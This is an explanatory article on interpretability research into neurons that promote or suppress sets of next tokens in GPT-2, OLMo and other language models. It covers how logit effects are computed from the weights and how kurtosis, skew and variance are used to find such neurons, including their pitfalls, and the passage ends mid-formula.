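# Neurons that promote or suppress a set of candidate next tokens in language models

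## How one neuron changes the next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still study closely, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, it gives every one of them a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Tens of thousands of small computing units called neurons contribute to the probabilities. Most neurons are hard to describe individually, but some are not. One neuron in a retrained copy of GPT-2 raises the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which in ordinary text are mostly years, and has little effect on nearly all other tokens. Another lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. *Universal Neurons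 in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes both, and calls the first kind prediction neurons and the second kind suppression neurons.

These neurons interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, because they can work out much of what the neurons do from the model's weights, without running the model on any text.

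### From text to logits

GPT-2, like most language models, is a transformer. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. In the medium-sized GPT-2, each vector has 1,024 entries. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each text position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, so a later layer can remove something only by adding its opposite.

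Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward layer, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP. The feed-forward layer contains the neurons and handles each position separately. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons in each, or 98,304 in all.

After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream, which means roughly that it rescales the vector to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. Out comes one number per token, the logit, and a high logit means a likely token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, its probability is

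$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

### What a single neuron adds

For an input $x$, the normalised residual stream at one position, a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a function that lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones to nearly zero. Every neuron owns one row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The row determines which inputs make the neuron fire. The column holds its output weights. Written out neuron by neuron, the same equation is

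$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_j a_j\, w^{j}_{\text{out}}, \qquad a_j = \sigma(w^{j}_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b^{j}_{\text{in}})$$

The number $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$. So all that a neuron ever does is add one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by one number that depends on the text. The context controls how much of the vector goes in, and training has already settled the direction. (Many newer models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two readings of the stream and can be strongly negative. A negative activation reverses the vector.)

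Because the residual stream is a sum, and multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ distributes over sums, the neuron's vector can be followed by itself all the way to the logits. What it adds to them directly is

$$\Delta z = \frac{a_j}{s}\; W_U\, w^{j}_{\text{out}}$$

The product $W_U w^{j}_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's logit effect. It contains one number for every token in the vocabulary and depends only on the weights. The divisor $s$ is the scale from the final normalisation. Suppose a neuron has a logit effect of 1.5 on every year token, and at some position in the text its activation is 4 and $s$ is 6. The neuron then adds $4 \times 1.5 / 6 = 1$ to the logit of every year. It adds nothing where its activation is zero. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the corresponding formula for one neuron and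 one token, without the scale, and call it direct logit attribution.

GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned multipliers and offsets. Llama 2 and other newer models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. An investigator can fold the learned multipliers into the neighbouring weight matrix and handle the subtraction by centring the weights. The division cannot be folded into the weights because the scale $s$ depends on the entire residual stream, including the neuron's own output. But at a given position $s$ is the same for all tokens, so it cannot change which tokens the neuron favours over others. Treating $s$ as a constant is usually harmless, except for a few neurons that act mainly by changing it.

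The formula also covers only the direct effect, the part of a neuron's influence that reaches the logits without passing through later components. The output of a neuron in layer 10 of 24 feeds into fourteen more layers, which may amplify the direct effect, cancel it or produce unrelated effects. No later layers process the output of a neuron in the last feed-forward layer, so the direct effect is its entire effect, apart from the scale. The logit effect is therefore a much more reliable guide to late neurons than to early ones.

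### From logits to probabilities

How much does an extra 1 on the logits matter? Take a set of tokens, say all the years, that together hold a share $p$ of the probability, and add $\delta$ to the logit of each. In the softmax formula every term that belongs to the set gets multiplied by $e^{\delta}$ and the other terms stay as they were, so the new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta} + (1 - p)}$$

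In terms of odds this is simpler: the odds of the set, $p/(1-p)$, get multiplied by $e^{\delta}$. If the years hold 10% of the probability, their odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Adding 1 to their logits multiplies that by $e \approx 2.718$ and gives 0.302, which is a share of about 23%. Subtracting 1 divides by the same factor and leaves about 4%. The effect of the same push depends heavily on where the set stood before:

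| Share before | After adding 1 | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 90% | 96% | 77% |

A neuron that promotes years can fire in the middle of a recipe and barely change the prediction, because a negligible probability is still negligible after it almost triples. The neuron has a large effect only where a year was already a fairly likely next token.

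Adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e$, so no probability changes. Only differences between logits matter. A neuron that raises the logits of year tokens by 1 and leaves the rest alone therefore has the same effect on the output as one that leaves the year tokens alone and lowers every other logit by 1. To settle on one description, Gurnee and colleagues first centre the unembedding matrix, which makes any neuron's effect on the logits average to zero over the vocabulary. An effect of zero then means that the neuron treats a token like the average token, and a positive or negative effect means that it raises or lowers the token's logit relative to that average.

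A neuron that pushes every token in the set equally also leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If "1987" was twice as likely as "1978" before the neuron fired, it still is afterwards. The neuron affects how likely a year is to come next, while other components determine which year. Real neurons do not push quite evenly, so they shift the relative probabilities a little.

A **prediction neuron** has a logit effect that is strongly positive for a small, related set of tokens and near zero for the rest. A **suppression neuron** has the same pattern, except that the strong effect is negative. A **partition neuron** raises the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the other. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that boosts tokens beginning with a space and suppresses those that do not. In GPT-2, the token for a whole word normally includes the space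 in front of it, so this neuron affects whether the next token starts a new word or continues the current one. If tokens with a leading space hold 60% of the probability, and the neuron adds 0.5 to their logits and subtracts 0.5 from all the others, the logit difference between the two groups shifts by 1. The odds of a leading space then rise from 1.5 to about 4.1, which raises the probability to about 80%.

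These definitions are based on a neuron's weights and don't specify when it fires. The names assume that its activation is positive. The definitions are also imprecise, because "strongly", "small" and "related" are matters of degree, but a program can still search for such neurons using the shape of the distribution of their logit effects.

### Reading the inside of a model in its output vocabulary

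The practice of translating a model's internals into tokens goes back to the logit lens, a technique from 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens score highest. In GPT-2 the results often make sense. Sometimes the middle layers give a rough prediction that later layers refine.

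The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Each layer only adds to the stream, so there is little reason for the model's internal coordinates to change from one layer to the next, but training can still change them. In some models the lens fails for most of the network. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model with a similar design, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows no interpretable prediction before layer 21. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the lens's unreliability in early layers as well established. It found that the top tokens there are mostly not among the thousand most frequent. This is probably because most of the vocabulary isn't either. The technique is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives it a section beside the tuned lens, which learns a separate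 correction for each layer. A neuron's logit effect comes from the same operation, applied to one neuron's output weights instead of the whole stream, so it is also unreliable in early layers.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to single neurons, proposing that each works like an entry in a lookup table, where the input weights are a key that matches a pattern in the text and the output weights are a value that holds a distribution over the tokens that tend to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. To study the keys, they sampled 160 neurons, ten per layer, and retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated each one most. They then asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one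 pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the same word. From layer 10 upwards, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

For the values, the team multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and compared the top token with the word that followed in the neuron's strongest trigger text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Among the 100 neurons with the most sharply peaked distributions, 97 of which were in the upper layers, 46 had at least one match among their top 50 triggers. One neuron's top token was "part", and "part" came next in 92% of its triggers, as in "owing in large part". The lookup-table picture therefore fits some late neurons very well. A 3.5% match rate is thousands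 of times better than chance on a strict test, which counts only the exact word out of about 270,000, but most late neurons' top tokens still did not match the next word. Neurons also act in combination. In at least 68% of the cases examined, a layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

### How many neurons make sense to a human reader

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined whether a neuron's top tokens have anything in common, rather than requiring the neuron to predict the exact next word. They start from the arithmetic above, in which a firing neuron multiplies each token's score by the exponential of its activation times the token's logit effect. The logit effects therefore give a fixed ranking of the vocabulary, and the activation sets the strength.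 They left normalisation out of this calculation and then checked how much that changed the top tokens. For GPT-2, the top 30 tokens with and without normalisation overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with about zero for random vectors. That overlap is high enough to identify a theme, but perhaps not to trust every word on a list.

The labelling study used the same Wikipedia model and the 12-layer version of GPT-2. The researchers again drew ten neurons per layer at random, for a total of 160 from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2. Graduate students saw each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens and looked for patterns that covered at least four of them. They described each pattern and classified it as semantic, syntactic or, for the Wikipedia model, names. Some lists were easy to label, such as "which, whose, Which, whom, where, who, wherein" for one GPT-2 neuron and "drinks, coffee,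 tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" for another.

The students assigned 55.1% of the neurons' top tokens to a pattern in the Wikipedia model and about 37% in GPT-2. They found 1.5 patterns per neuron in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2. Because people find patterns in noise, the study also tested random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The students still assigned 22.7% of the tokens to a pattern for the Wikipedia model and 16% for GPT-2. The gap is more convincing for semantic patterns. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the real neurons' tokens fit a semantic pattern, against 4% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the students found no semantic or syntactic patterns for the random vectors. The researchers think the true rates are higher because the task was hard (8.5 minutes per neuron) and the lists were full of word fragments and obscure names. They may be right, but trained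 readers found no theme for more than half of a typical GPT-2 neuron's top tokens.

When the students labelled the combined output of a feed-forward layer instead of single neurons, coverage fell to 19.7% in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2, excluding stop words and punctuation. This is a reason to study individual neurons, and the approach has also worked on newer models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) scored the feed-forward neurons of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 on standard interpretability tests and found that their scores were in a similar range to those of features extracted by a separately trained network.

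In an intervention test, the 2022 team also picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens, as read from the weights, were words like "safe" and "thank". They held those neurons' activations at a high value while the model continued 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke abuse. The share of toxic continuations dropped from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Promotion and suppression

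The title of the 2022 paper states a stronger claim, that feed-forward layers work by promoting tokens. The evidence came from running a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 sentences. In each layer, the researchers took the ten neurons that added the most to the stream and scored how far each pushed the leading candidate up or down. When a layer lifted the eventual winner into first place, the ten scores averaged 1.3, and the highest was 8.5. When a layer displaced a candidate from first place, that candidate's scores averaged only 0.1. The paper concludes that candidates lose first place because others overtake them, not because they are pushed down.

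However, strong pushes in both directions were cancelling out in the near-zero average, since the ten scores for a losing candidate ranged from −3.6 to 4.0. The labelling study could not have detected neurons that lower a coherent set of tokens, because those tokens are at the bottom of a neuron's list and the students saw only the top. In the paper's own data, the pattern also broke down in the last two layers of GPT-2, where some of the strongest neurons sharply lowered the leading candidate's score. Geva and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to a small group of neurons, 1.7% of the total, that promote either very rare or very common tokens and are active mostly when the prediction is easy. Their 2020 paper had put more weight on suppression. It noted that when a feed-forward layer changes the leading candidate, the new leader is rarely the layer's own top token, and guessed that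 the layer might "veto" the old one.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that neurons suppress candidate tokens, at least near the end of the network. They examined the entire distribution of logit effects for every neuron in five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds. In all five, prediction neurons became more common through the second half of the network, followed by a sudden shift to suppression neurons in the final layers. Late layers, they wrote, "build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts in the vocabulary space". They suggest that the earlier neurons assemble the prediction and the final suppression neurons sharpen it or improve its calibration. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also attributes suppression to groups of neurons in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, including holding down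 a plausible default word that becomes the prediction when the group is removed.

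## Finding candidate neurons from their output weights

A search for prediction, suppression and partition neurons needs only the model's weights and no text. A program computes every neuron's logit effect, reduces each effect to three summary statistics and ranks the neurons by them. GPT-2 medium's logit effects contain almost five billion numbers, but the program can work through them one layer at a time. A layer has about 206 million numbers, which take up less than a gigabyte, and the program can discard them once it has computed the statistics. The ranking gives a shortlist of neurons whose logit effects have the right shape. The statistics don't show whether the tokens at the extremes are related, so someone still has to read those tokens.

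### Preparing the weights

Multiplying a downloaded model's unmodified weights gives slightly wrong logit effects because it ignores the final normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore first adjust the weights in ways that leave the model's predictions unchanged.

The first step is to fold the normalisation's learned multipliers into the unembedding matrix by multiplying each entry of every token's vector by the matching multiplier. Skipping this step can misstate a neuron's effects. For example, if a residual stream has only two entries, with multipliers 2 and 0.5, a neuron might add 1 to both. If token A's vector is (1, 0) and token B's is (0, 1), the original matrix gives both tokens an effect of 1, but the model raises A's logit four times as much as B's. With a thousand entries, errors like this can reorder the top of a neuron's token list. The learned offsets can be ignored because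 their contribution to the logits is the same whether or not the neuron fires.

Some models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo-7B, have no learned normalisation weights to fold. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) ran this kind of search on OLMo-7B in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

The next step is to centre the output weights by subtracting each output vector's mean from its entries. GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, so a neuron that added 1 to every entry would have no effect. Most output vectors contain a uniform part like this, and centring keeps it out of the results. The vector (3, 1, 1, −1), for instance, has a mean of 1, so only (2, 0, 0, −2) remains after the subtraction. Centring is wrong for Llama 2 and other models whose normalisation doesn't subtract the mean. In those models the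 mean does affect the logits, so a script written for GPT-2 would remove a real part of every neuron's output.

Finally, the program centres the unembedding matrix, as described earlier, by subtracting the average token vector from every token's vector. Write $w$ for a neuron's output weights, $\bar w$ for the mean of their entries, $u_t$ for the vector of token $t$, $\gamma$ for the multipliers and $V$ for the number of tokens. The prepared logit effect is then

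$$\ell_t = \Big(\gamma \odot u_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \gamma \odot u_v\Big)\cdot\big(w - \bar w\,\mathbf{1}\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

### Dot product or cosine

The logit effect is a dot product. Its size depends on the length of the neuron's output vector, the length of the token's vector and the angle between them. Many studies use the cosine instead, which divides out both lengths and always lies between −1 and 1:

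$$c_t = \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot \tilde w}{\lVert \tilde u_t\rVert\,\lVert \tilde w\rVert}$$

The tildes mark the prepared vectors. Dividing by the length of a neuron's output weights rescales all of the neuron's numbers equally, which changes their variance but not their skew or kurtosis. This makes variances easier to compare between neurons, because that length means little by itself. In a gated neuron, the activation is proportional to one of the two readings of the stream. If you double the output weights and halve the weights of that reading, the neuron behaves as before, but the variance of its logit effect is four times as large, while the cosines don't change.

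Dividing by the length of the token's vector has larger consequences, because that length varies from token to token. If two token vectors are at the same angle to a neuron's output weights but one is three times as long, the neuron changes that token's logit three times as much, even though the cosines are equal. The dot product is therefore the right measure of a neuron's effect on the prediction. The cosine is better for finding which tokens the neuron points towards, since tokens with long vectors can't dominate the ranking.

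The choice between dot products and cosines also affects how much the preparation matters. Centring the unembedding matrix shifts all of a neuron's dot products by the same amount, so it changes where they lie relative to zero but not their variance, skew or kurtosis. It can change these statistics for cosines, because it alters the length and direction of every token's vector. For cosines in GPT-2, the program should also subtract the mean of each token vector's own entries after folding. The normalisation prevents that part of the vector from affecting the logits, but leaving it in would lengthen the vector and shrink the cosines.

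Gurnee and colleagues plot dot products for single neurons but compute their summary statistics from cosines. Gerstner and Schütze also use cosines. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses dot products. A cutoff from one of these studies may therefore not suit another.

### Variance, skew and kurtosis

The three statistics treat a neuron's effects on the whole vocabulary as a distribution. With $\mu$ for the mean effect, they are

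$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t(\ell_t-\mu)^2,\qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t\Big(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^3,\qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t\Big(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^4$$

For the cosine version, $c_t$ replaces $\ell_t$. Variance measures how widely the effects are spread. Skew keeps the sign of each deviation, so it is positive when the extreme values are mostly above the mean and negative when they are mostly below. Kurtosis measures how much the extremes dominate. Because it raises deviations to the fourth power, a token ten standard deviations from the mean contributes 10,000 times as much as a token one standard deviation away.

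Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and a neuron has an effect of exactly 1 on 300 of them. Its effects on the rest are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean effect is 0.006 and the overall standard deviation is about 0.126, so each of the 300 tokens lies 7.9 standard deviations above the mean. The fourth power of 7.9 is nearly 3,900, so the 300 tokens contribute about 23 of a total kurtosis of 24, although they make up only 0.6% of the vocabulary. The table compares this neuron with three others.

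| Logit effect | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern, all tokens scatter around 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 3 |
| 300 tokens at 1, the rest around 0 | 0.016 | 2.8 | 24 |
| 300 tokens at −1, the rest around 0 | 0.016 | −2.8 | 24 |
| Half the tokens around 0.5, half around −0.5 | 0.26 | 0 | 1.2 |

Flipping the sign of the effect turns the prediction neuron into a suppression neuron and changes only the skew. The partition neuron in the last row has no outliers, because its effect on every token is about one standard deviation from the mean. Its kurtosis is therefore below that of a normal distribution, but its variance is 16 times that of the prediction neuron. We can therefore search for prediction neurons by high kurtosis with positive skew, suppression neurons by high kurtosis with negative skew, and partition neurons by high variance.

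High kurtosis develops during training. Avrahamy and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B, a later OLMo model, through training on four trillion tokens. At the start, the median kurtosis of its neurons was close to that of a normal distribution. It rose sharply early in training and then levelled off.

They also examined some neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had linked to particular concepts. Disabling these neurons makes the model worse at producing knowledge about those concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, because the concept neurons are also known for having coherent lists of top tokens, which is close to what kurtosis measures.

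Evidence from Gurnee and colleagues avoids this problem. They selected neurons in GPT-2 medium by activation alone, keeping those that fired on the same text as close counterparts in four other training runs. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified. Almost all of those in the later layers had the output weights of a prediction, suppression or partition neuron.

### Choosing a cutoff

The definitions don't specify how high a prediction neuron's kurtosis must be. Gurnee and colleagues use a kurtosis above 10 in some analyses, for example to select late neurons in GPT-2 medium before plotting their skew. Elsewhere in the paper they give the normal distribution a kurtosis of 3, so their cutoff is probably 7 on the excess scale, which subtracts 3. The two scales are easy to confuse, and the difference matters with a cutoff this low.

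Gerstner and Schütze used much stricter criteria. They classed the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons. To find prediction and suppression neurons, they used only kurtosis, which they had found to correlate strongly with the size of the skew. They set the cutoff at an excess kurtosis of 230.9736 so that none of these neurons would also be partition neurons. Of the model's 352,256 neurons, 1,319 counted as prediction neurons and 410 as suppression neurons, together about 0.5%. The total is more reliable than the split between the two types, because Gerstner and Schütze had to guess each neuron's usual sign from its weights, a method they call "not very trustworthy". They had to do this because OLMo's neurons are gated and can have negative activations.

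What kind of neuron can reach 231? Consider the best possible case, in which a neuron has the same effect on a share $p$ of the vocabulary and no effect whatever on the rest. Its kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

and ordinary scatter among the other tokens only lowers it. For 300 tokens out of 50,000 this gives about 165, or 162 on the excess scale. A neuron that promotes 300 tokens equally therefore fails the OLMo cutoff, however strong the effect. Even in this ideal case, the largest group that can pass has about 210 tokens. A group can be larger if the effects are uneven, because then a few strong tokens produce most of the kurtosis. A cutoff of 231 therefore favours neurons that act on a handful of tokens, such as the various spellings of one word, while a cutoff of 10 also admits neurons that act on several hundred years.

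The researchers fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance, so it isn't evidence of how common such neurons are. The lowest variance among them was 0.0007, only about three times the 0.00024 expected by chance for cosines between unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of OLMo-7B's residual stream. A strong prediction neuron can also exceed this cutoff. If 300 tokens have a cosine of 0.3 with a neuron and the rest scatter at the chance level, the variance is 0.00078 and the kurtosis is about 78. The variance rule would classify this neuron as a partition neuron.

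This has probably happened in OLMo. The oddly precise kurtosis cutoff suggests that at least one of the 1,000 "partition" neurons has an excess kurtosis of about 231, whereas a neuron that divides the vocabulary in half should have a kurtosis near 1. Requiring low kurtosis as well as high variance would exclude such neurons.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) report much higher numbers in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They prepared the weights of 11 models from three families and looked for high kurtosis with positive or negative skew, following the procedure of Gurnee and colleagues. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons per layer counted as prediction neurons and 25% as suppression neurons. These densities are five to eight times those of GPT-2 and three to seven times those of Pythia, a family of open research models. Since the study treated all three families alike,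 the gap between them may reflect a real difference. The gap between Phi and OLMo-7B is much harder to interpret because the selection rules differ as well as the models, and the cutoff alone could account for much of it.

Kurtosis also depends on vocabulary size. If the neuron with 300 tokens had the same effect on the same tokens in a model with a vocabulary of 128,000, roughly the size of Llama 3's, its kurtosis would be 17 instead of 24. Ranking neurons within a layer is therefore safer than reusing a cutoff from another model.

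The concept neurons show roughly how long a ranked list has to be. If the median one in OLMo-7B is at the 95th percentile, a search that keeps the top 5% of each layer misses about half of them. Keeping 5% of the model's 352,256 neurons also leaves about 17,600 to examine, ten times as many as Gerstner and Schütze's prediction and suppression neurons combined. A strict cutoff is suitable for finding a few clear examples to study, but finding every neuron that promotes or suppresses years requires a much lower cutoff and sorting through many irrelevant neurons.

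### False hits

A neuron can have high kurtosis because of its effect on a single token. If we raise one token's effect to 3 for the neuron with no pattern in the table, which is 30 times the standard deviation of the others, its kurtosis jumps from 3 to about 19, well above Gurnee and colleagues' cutoff. The neuron has a real effect on that token, but it doesn't act on a group. Its skew hints at this, at only about 0.5 compared with 2.8 for the neuron that acts on a group of 300. A more direct check is to delete the most extreme token and recompute the kurtosis, which falls back to 3 for the single-token neuron but barely changes for the group of 300. Some searches rank neurons by their largest effect on any token, which is quicker but can't separate these two cases.

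Every vocabulary contains some "glitch tokens", which almost never occurred in training. When Avrahamy and colleagues wrote a program to look for directions with high kurtosis, it kept converging on these tokens because their vectors have extreme lengths. The researchers had to exclude a list of known cases.

An ordinary dot-product search has the same weakness. Suppose 50 of 50,000 tokens have vectors ten times as long as the others. Neurons pointing in random directions would then have an average kurtosis of roughly 27, and nearly all of them would look like prediction or suppression neurons for the same 50 tokens.

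Cosines solve this problem by ignoring length, but they can mislead when vectors are very short. Tokens that were barely trained can end up with almost identical vectors, and their high cosine similarity makes them look like a closely related group, however short the vectors are. The same can happen with padding rows, which some models add to the unembedding matrix without corresponding tokens. The program should drop these rows before it starts.

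It should also compute the same statistics for a few thousand random vectors, using the model's unembedding matrix. If random vectors often exceed the cutoff, the cutoff is too low or the token list needs cleaning. This baseline is better than the textbook value of 3, which assumes the token vectors are well behaved.

**Token frequency.** Some neurons push common tokens one way and rare tokens the other. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick compared vectors from throughout the smallest GPT-2 with the model's vocabulary and found that the tokens closest to a vector were often all very frequent or all very rare. GPT-2 has a built-in bias towards common words like "the" and "and" and against rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", so he hid any result whose tokens had a large total bias. He admits that this filter is too blunt. Some of the hidden vectors may be noise and others may carry information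 unrelated to words, but the filter would also hide a neuron that promotes commas or "the". It probably removed a genuine match in one of his own examples.

A neuron that makes all common words more likely is not quite a false hit, because it does change the prediction, but the tokens it promotes don't share a meaning or form. An investigator can identify such neurons without discarding them by plotting each neuron's logit effects against how often each token occurs in ordinary text. If frequency explains most of the pattern, a label based on the ten tokens the neuron promotes most would be misleading.

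A high kurtosis in an early layer may have nothing to do with predicting the next token, because later layers can rewrite an early neuron's output. This is a particular concern in GPT-2, which uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens. If the output weights of a neuron in layer 1 point towards "Canada", the neuron may be promoting "Canada" as the next word, or it may be adding detail to the model's representation of a "Canada" it has just read. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the first two layers that fire on one particular token, and they suggest that the model uses them to extend its stored vector for that token. They repeated their search on five Pythia models, which have separate input and output vectors, and found largely the same overall pattern. The shared vectors are therefore unlikely to have created the pattern, but this doesn't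 show what any single early neuron does.

Looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing a token, are an extreme case. A neuron in the repeated layers has the same weights, and so the same label, on every pass, but its output goes directly to the logits only on the last pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found prediction and suppression neurons in the repeated layers of the model Ouro, which has to convert the residual stream back from a form that resembles output tokens at the start of each new pass. In the other looped models in the study, these neurons tended to be in a final set of layers that runs only once, where their labels are easier to trust.

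### Misses

Large groups of tokens are easy to miss because kurtosis tends to be higher when few tokens have outlying effects. The table below again uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and varies how many have an effect of 1. The effects on the remaining tokens are scattered around 0, as before.

| Tokens in the group | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.011 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 1.5 | 16 |
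| 300 | 0.016 | 2.8 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 3.6 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 0.066 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.168 | 1.3 | 3 |

Kurtosis peaks when a neuron promotes around 500 tokens, then declines as that number grows. A neuron that promotes a fifth of the vocabulary has a large, orderly effect but the same kurtosis as a neuron with no pattern. Its variance and skew still distinguish it. Checking variance as well is therefore useful when looking for broad categories, such as all tokens that begin with a capital letter, because filtering by kurtosis alone would discard these neurons.

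Kurtosis can also miss small groups of tokens. Thirty tokens with an effect of 1 produce a kurtosis of only 8, below even the lenient cutoff, though doubling the effect to 2 raises it to 64. The strength of the effect matters just as much for larger groups. If the 300 tokens have an effect of 0.5 instead of 1, the kurtosis drops from 24 to about 5. At 0.3 it is 3.2, which is almost impossible to tell from noise, although all 300 tokens are still three standard deviations above the rest. Kurtosis is therefore a way to detect strong effects on few tokens, not a general test of whether a neuron's tokens belong together.

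Some neurons promote one group of tokens and suppress another. If 300 tokens have an effect of 1 and another 300 have an effect of −1, the kurtosis is about 26 but the skew is zero. A search based on kurtosis alone will find such a neuron, but one that also requires a clear skew will miss it. If neurons are labeled by the sign of their skew, this neuron's label will be arbitrary. It would be better to inspect both ends of the token list when the kurtosis is high and the skew is close to zero.

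A neuron may also combine several weaker groups of tokens, none of which is strong enough to stand out. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to find them. It starts with one of the neuron's weight vectors and searches for a vector with higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, so the next vector has to involve different tokens. After 50 rounds, the vectors together account for nearly all of the original. Processing one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 9,216 neurons per layer, takes about 3.8 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so the method is practical but much slower than computing three statistics.

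ROTATE maximises kurtosis, so the high kurtosis of its vectors doesn't show that they are meaningful. In one test of whether they are, the researchers inserted a neuron's output weights into the model in place of a word, using a prompt designed to make the model describe what the weights represent. They then removed one ROTATE vector from the weights and repeated the test. The tokens belonging to that vector appeared 87% to 90% less often. When they removed a different vector from the same neuron instead, those tokens appeared 14% to 24% more often on average, though with wide variation. This is good evidence that a neuron can contain several separable groups of tokens even when its overall kurtosis is unremarkable. It doesn't mean that the model can use the groups separately, because a neuron has only one set of output weights and affects all of its groups whenever it fires.

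The search can also miss a neuron that influences the prediction in some way other than through its direct effect on the logits. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has the lowest variance in the model and almost no direct effect on any token. But it has some of the largest weights in the model, and it changes how confident the prediction is by altering the scale of the final normalisation.

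## Naming the token set and checking when the neuron fires

To name the set that a shortlisted neuron acts on, an investigator has to find a property, such as "contains a digit", that the strongly affected tokens have and the others lack. The investigator can usually spot a candidate within seconds by reading the top of the sorted list. A program can then check whether the property separates the two groups across the whole vocabulary.

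### Scoring a label against the whole vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test is a yes-or-no label. Some labels depend on spelling, such as whether a token is all capitals or contains a digit. Others come from spaCy, a software library that tags the grammatical role of words in running text. A label splits the tokens into two groups, and its score is the share of the variance that the split removes:

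$$R = 1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

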